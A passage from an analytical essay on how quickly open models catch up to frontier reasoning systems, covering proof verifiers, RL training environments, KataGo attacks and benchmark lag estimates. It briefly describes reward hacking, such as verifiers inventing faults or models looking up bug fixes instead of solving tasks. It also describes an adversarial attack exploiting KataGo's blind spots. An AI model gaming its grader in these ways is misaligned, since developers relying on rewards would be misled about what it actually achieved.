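Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which every step of a proof is written as code. A program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. As in Go, the check doesn't require anyone to know the answer in advance, and persuasive writing doesn't affect the result.

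The weak point is translating the problem into Lean, where a mistake can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a carelessly written theorem may be true for a reason unrelated to the original problem. Lean also can't grade proofs written in ordinary language, which is how mathematicians usually write.

DeepSeek returned to ordinary proofs ten months after R1. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a language model trained to act as the checker, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier learned to predict the score (s), and its reward depended on how close its prediction (s′) came:

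R = 1 − |s′ − s|

If the mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, the reward was 0.5. But the verifier could get the full reward for correctly scoring a bad proof as 0 while inventing its faults. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The second model's average rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

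DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a model to write a proof and then assess it. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment 24%. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment received a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof received nothing if the model rated it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model correctly identified the flaws. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

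As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. DeepSeek had the verifier examine each new proof many times, because repeated attempts are more likely to catch a real fault. If a second check confirmed enough of the verifier's fault reports, the proof got the lowest score they supported. If it confirmed none, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and DeepSeek says they agreed well with expert judgement.

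The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the model can't have earned these results just by fooling its verifier.

This is good evidence that contest proofs can move up the ranking, although checking them takes a lot of compute, whereas checking an AIME answer only requires comparing two numbers. For each of these problems, DeepSeek started with 64 proofs and had the model examine each one 64 times, producing 4,096 reports before any revision. The verifier also learned its standards from mathematicians, so a lab following DeepSeek would need to hire experts or get the verifier.

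### Rubrics and simulated workplaces

Like DeepSeek's scoring guide for proofs, a rubric for other kinds of work divides a vague judgement into narrower ones that a model can apply more consistently. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of slide presentations. A data company might hire management consultants and designers to write the rubric or grade sample slides, and the AI developer then uses the rubric to reward a model's attempts. When a language model does the grading, the model in training can still exploit the grader's mistakes, so a rubric probably reduces reward hacking without ending it.

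Companies often sell rubrics and other graders as part of a training environment, a simulated setting in which a model can take actions such as running code or clicking buttons. One example is a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to make a table of revenue by region. The grader then compares the table with a reference solution. A single copy of the program can support hundreds of tasks.

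Some environments are elaborate. The data company Turing invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, whose simulated staff have salaries and personal lives, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*. One simulated lawsuit comes with more than 100 fictional documents.

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people who build or use environments. The builders include specialised startups, older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, and teams inside the AI companies. Software companies also seem to help build environments around their own products. The table gives the prices Barber and Denain report.

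| What the buyer gets | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

People in the industry consistently named reward hacking as a top concern. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the solution online or open a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One of them said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". Getting a grader to meet that standard takes many rounds of correction.

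The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several people wanted a model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, so that some attempts earn a reward. Wording can change the difficulty a lot. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents in a calendar environment succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar, and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

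Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing over each task's lifetime, so saving money on the task itself is unwise. Mechanize assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts per run, $15 per million tokens and five runs. It took the figure of 64 attempts from R1, but DeepSeek used 16, which would lower the total to $600. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading labs to pay more for them.

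Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments, and forecasts that spending will grow three to five times into 2026. Even if Anthropic now spends $90 million a year, fivefold growth would bring that to $450 million, less than half of $1 billion.

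Wing VC has a stake in the industry as an investor in Bespoke Labs, which builds environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

### Blind spots that exact scoring left in KataGo

A program trained with a perfect checker can still have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacking program loses to amateurs, but it won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting and 72% when KataGo's search examined ten million positions per move.

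The attack wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and capturing the whole ring, a threat KataGo doesn't detect until it is too late. The rules scored every game correctly. KataGo probably has this weakness because self-play seldom produced such positions, so it had little chance to learn from them. The weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

An earlier attack won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting a difference between the formal rules and ordinary play. KataGo had trained under computer rules that count every stone left on the board. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game by passing too. KataGo scored nothing for an area it had surrounded, because some of the attacker's stones were still inside. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them.

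The ring attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker hadn't trained against, and human experts learned to use it unaided. Programs that learn by similar methods can therefore share blind spots. The same could be true of reasoning models, since a high AIME score mostly measures performance on typical contest problems and is weak evidence of performance on unusual ones.

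### Where private tasks could slow copying

A private stock of tasks and checkers would slow copying most in software engineering and office work, and least in mathematics. DeepSeek could collect most of R1's questions from public exams, contests and websites, and so could its followers. Buying the same number of agent tasks, 80,000 at $200 to $2,000 each, would cost $16 million to $160 million, or about 54 to 540 times what DeepSeek spent on R1's last stage of training. A follower might need far fewer, since one agent task can involve much more work than one mathematics problem.

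Some of the training material is also hard to buy. Barber and Denain heard that labs are building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. ChinaTalk reports that data companies pay large sums for businesses' private code, including the bugs and the fixes. A lab trying to catch up could reconstruct AlphaZero's method from a published paper, but it can't reconstruct this material that way.

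The leader's advantage can grow. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train one agent, and that labs reuse such environments for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, slightly more than DeepSeek's reported combined computing bill for R1 and its base model.

But environments also go out of date. Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds them for finance, says their complexity has to double every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. A lab a year behind could still learn from older environments if their owner sold them.

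Many suppliers sell to several rivals. Halluminate's chief executive told Inc. Russia that four of the five large American labs with closed models are paying customers. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that help Chinese labs this way and estimates their data sales to those labs at roughly half a billion dollars, only part of it for environments. When a supplier sells to both the leading lab and a follower, the follower's main obstacle is the price.

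Open projects are of limited help. OpenEnv provides a common format for packaging environments so that other developers can run them, but someone still has to write the tasks and fix the graders.

A trailing lab may not need a leader's environments if it can train on the leader's worked solutions, as many groups did with R1. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to prefer worked examples because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Private environments therefore protect a leader best when it also hides its models' chains of thought and limits access to their finished work.

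## Have later reasoning systems been matched as fast as o1?

The 130 days between o1 and R1 were fairly typical, though followers took longer to match some later systems. An open model equalled the leaders' score at the 2025 mathematics olympiad after about four months. Open models took between three and thirteen months to match o3, depending on the starting date and what counts as a match. On long programming jobs, the best open model of June 2026 was still well behind a rival released 131 days earlier.

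### o3

OpenAI announced o3, its next large reasoning model, on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek matched o1. The new model was better than o1, but OpenAI did not release it until 16 April 2025.

AIME soon stopped being useful for comparing models, because by 2026 both open and closed models scored 97% or more on a mock version of the exam. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, is a better measure for o3. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.3. The table shows how some of the strongest open models compare.

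| Open model | Weights released | Index score | Days after o3's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 229 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 286 |

Qwen's model scored 1.5 points below o3 in July, but its uncertainty range is 142.3 to 153.0 and o3's is 144.2 to 154.3, so the two could easily have been equal. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored higher than o3 by late January 2026, which is the latest reasonable date for a match.

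A strict reading of the index also makes o1 look slower to copy. On this broad mix of tests, o1 scores 142.8 and DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scores 142.2, so even the improved R1 was slightly behind. The July Qwen model was clearly ahead of o1. The table compares the two cases in days.

| Standard and starting date | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly level, from the announcement | 130 | 217 |
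| Roughly level, from the full release | 46 | 100 |
| Higher index score, from the announcement | at most 316 | at most 403 |
| Higher index score, from the full release | at most 232 | at most 286 |

o3 took longer on every row, by anything from a quarter to a factor of two. The first two rows are the less reliable ones, because R1's match with o1 rests mainly on mathematics and contest programming, and Qwen's match with o3 rests on the index. The announcement dates also flatter OpenAI a little. Epoch AI scored the o3 that customers got in April, which may not have been identical to the one OpenAI showed in December.

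### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model with a trained verifier, solved five of the same six problems. DeepSeek released it with open weights in late November, a little over four months later.

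That is almost exactly how long it took to match o1, which is some evidence against the hypothesis. Olympiad problems require written proofs, and there is no easy, exact way to check them, so this capability should have spread more slowly than the ability to produce correct contest answers. DeepSeek took no longer, even though it had to build a checker first.

The evidence for a match is decent, but a score of five out of six is a coarse measure. Two quite different systems could both reach it, and one more or one fewer solved problem would change the verdict. DeepSeek's model was also tested on problems whose solutions had been online for months, while the leaders' systems attempted them when they were new. OpenAI didn't release its system at the time, so outsiders couldn't test both models on new problems.

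### Long programming jobs

In agentic coding, a model does a programming job by itself, reading files, running code, looking at the errors and trying again, sometimes for hours. No single announcement started this the way o1 started reasoning models, so the date for the leader is partly a matter of choice. A sensible one is 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

The Beijing company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 on 16 June and placed its coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a United States government body that tests AI models, checked that claim. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but reports that it was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private test called PortBench.

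In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language. Hidden tests then measure how much of the new version works. The table gives CAISI's scores in percent, with a public coding test and a set of mock AIME problems for comparison.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
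| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Mock AIME problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The first two columns show open models. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 36 points on PortBench, 6 on SWE-bench Verified and 1 on mathematics. Part of the contrast must come from the tests themselves, since no model can lead by much on a test where all of them score near the maximum. Developers can also train models on public problems or similar ones, but they can't do that with PortBench.

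PortBench tasks are also among the easiest software tasks to check, because the original tool defines the correct behaviour. If a good checker were enough, open models should have scored close to the leading models. Open-model developers may lack enough long, realistic training tasks, which the leading companies buy or build in private.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues later judged the open models more favourably. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), they wrote that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They also say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely an exaggeration. Doing "many of" the same tasks is some way short of a measured match, so this step has no firm end date.

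### How far behind open models have been in general

Three hand-picked cases could mislead, so this section also uses Epoch AI's broader estimates. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open models had trailed the leading models by an average of three months since January 2023. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months.

For the later estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the leading model wasn't significantly better than it. To allow for noise, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those trials.

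That definition of catching up is generous. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. By the strict standard, K2.6 was at least 153 days behind at release.

Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points in 2026, against about 7 in the earlier estimate, but the two figures use different scales. The earlier article compares 7 points to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which is less than 3 points in the 2026 scores. The estimates in months are safer to compare, and a rise from three months to four is small next to the difference that the choice of standard makes.

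Both estimates may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves.

Government testers have focused most on cyber attacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found them four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had put the gap at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

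The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran the models through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the leading model.

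So the lag grew with the length of the task, as one would expect from the PortBench result. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI warns against applying any of these figures to other capabilities.

CAISI's tests also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, and the result is more credible because the two institutes used different tasks. For overall ability, CAISI compares GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data and put the general lag at four to eight months.

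Newer estimates cover nearly the same range. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

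The smallest recent figure, 64 days, is from December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and counted the days from the first closed model with an equal score to the release of each open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind.

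Raschka's method also gives R1 a lag of 130 days, but for a slightly different reason. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, so on this index the weaker o1-preview was already at R1's level.

| Source and date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | many benchmarks, from January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | many benchmarks, from January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict standard |
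| AISI, July 2026 | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | overall ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | many benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

Raschka's figures are low partly because he measures each model when its lag is shortest. The lag then grows daily until the next open model arrives, and Epoch AI's average includes that growth. The choice of test also matters. In November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its separate Intelligence Index so that developers could not train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Later that month, K3.1 Pro scored 47 on that index and Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, so the two do not seem nearly tied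 on this test.

### Was R1 easy because little had been spent?

The short lag between o1 and R1 in January 2025 could have been lucky timing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, nine days after R1 came out. He wrote that results improve smoothly as companies scale up a kind of training, with each tenfold increase in spending bringing a further gain. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new, he argued, that every company was still spending little on it. Going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and any company with a strong base model could afford that.

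Each further gain would cost more. If every tenfold increase in spending brings an equal gain, the first costs an extra $0.9 million, the second $9 million and the third $90 million. Amodei expected spending to reach hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He called early 2025 a "crossover point" at which several companies could produce good reasoning models, and predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true". He was arguing for tighter American controls on chip exports to China, and his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, so he had reasons to think R1 less of a threat than it looked.

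The evidence supports his account of the starting point. The last stage of R1's training cost less than a third of the $1 million he had in mind. Epoch AI also attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than to much more computing.

Spending did then rise quickly. OpenAI staff said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, presumably meaning the reinforcement learning. But that increase can't explain why o3 took longer to match. If o1's last training stage cost about as much as R1's, ten times that is only about $3 million, and Amodei himself cites reports that DeepSeek had about $1 billion worth of chips.

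In May 2025 Epoch AI examined how long such jumps in reinforcement-learning compute could continue. A run costing $1 million takes roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, while the largest pre-training runs took more than 10²⁶, at least 200 times as many. That leaves room for a little over two more tenfold jumps before reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. At the pace from o1 to o3, the leading labs would use up those tenfold jumps in about a year.

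OpenAI's plots for o1 showed accuracy rising with the logarithm of training compute, and results published since then suggest that the slope is shallow. Ten times as much reinforcement learning seems to improve a model as much as letting it think for three times as long. A follower that can afford only a tenth of the leader's reinforcement learning could then catch up by letting its model think longer, at three times the cost per answer. That is expensive for customers, but it doesn't put the capability out of reach. A large lead in spending therefore produces a fairly small lead in ability, which weakens Amodei's conclusion even if his premises are right.

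His essay also judged DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model without reasoning training, to be close to American models seven to ten months older. If R1's four-month lag was a temporary exception, the lag should have returned to that range as spending grew. Almost two years later, most estimates are between three and seven months. Epoch AI's general estimate has risen by only a month, and AISI found that the lag on cyber attacks shrank between 2025 and July 2026, so there is little sign of the return to longer lags that his argument implied.

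Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, by Raschka's measure. It was an ordinary language model, released before o1. Open models could evidently catch up fast without a cheap new kind of training, so neither the newness of reinforcement learning nor its checkable rewards can be the whole reason R1 caught up so quickly.

Training compute has also been a poor guide to which developers keep up. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 202 days later. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 86 times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, an 86-fold reduction would take more than three years. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, and xAI may have used its computers inefficiently. Still,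 an error in the estimates would have to be enormous to explain the discrepancy.

One way to save that much is distillation, which means training a model on the leaders' outputs. If followers have relied on distillation, the lag should grow once leaders make it harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and that the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The article suggests that the gap could widen from three to six months to as much as nine.

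The nine-month lag is a forecast, and several of the Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is weak evidence against the forecast, because Moonshot probably did most of that model's training before the October changes. Models released in 2027 will be a much better test. If their lag reaches nine months, Amodei will look right about chips, but early, though it will be hard to say how much of the change was due to chips and how much to distillation.

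### Fixed and moving targets

DeepMind largely stopped developing Go programs after AlphaZero, so ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo had a fixed level of play to surpass, and even the slowest of them could expect to surpass it eventually. Nobody knows how far ahead AlphaZero's successors would have been by 2019 if DeepMind had kept a team on Go.

The companies behind language models have kept releasing new ones. By the time Kimi K2.5 passed o3, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which was more than 5 points ahead of Kimi K2.5. K3.1 Pro drew level with Claude Fable 5.1 on 4 November 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Google released new flagship models within another nine days. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, though the model hadn't changed.

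Hacking tests show the same movement. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and the best American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, scored 57.2%. Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2 and set a record for open models, The Decoder reported, but by then the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The two rounds of testing may have used different settings, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

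An open model that stays four months behind a moving leader has to improve as fast as the leader does. Go's followers had a much easier task because DeepMind stopped at AlphaZero. If OpenAI had stopped at o1, open models would have been ahead on the broad index by July 2025, and the outcome would look much like Go's. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the leaders' earlier results within a year or less.

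The continued release of stronger models also gives followers some help. Each release shows what is possible, as o1 did, and provides new outputs to learn from. KataGo got neither from DeepMind after 2018, so its later improvements had to come from its own games.

Followers can also stop releasing their models' weights. Alibaba, whose open Qwen models were important to the replications of R1, released Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without its weights. If more companies withhold weights, open models will fall further behind even where the followers are keeping up.
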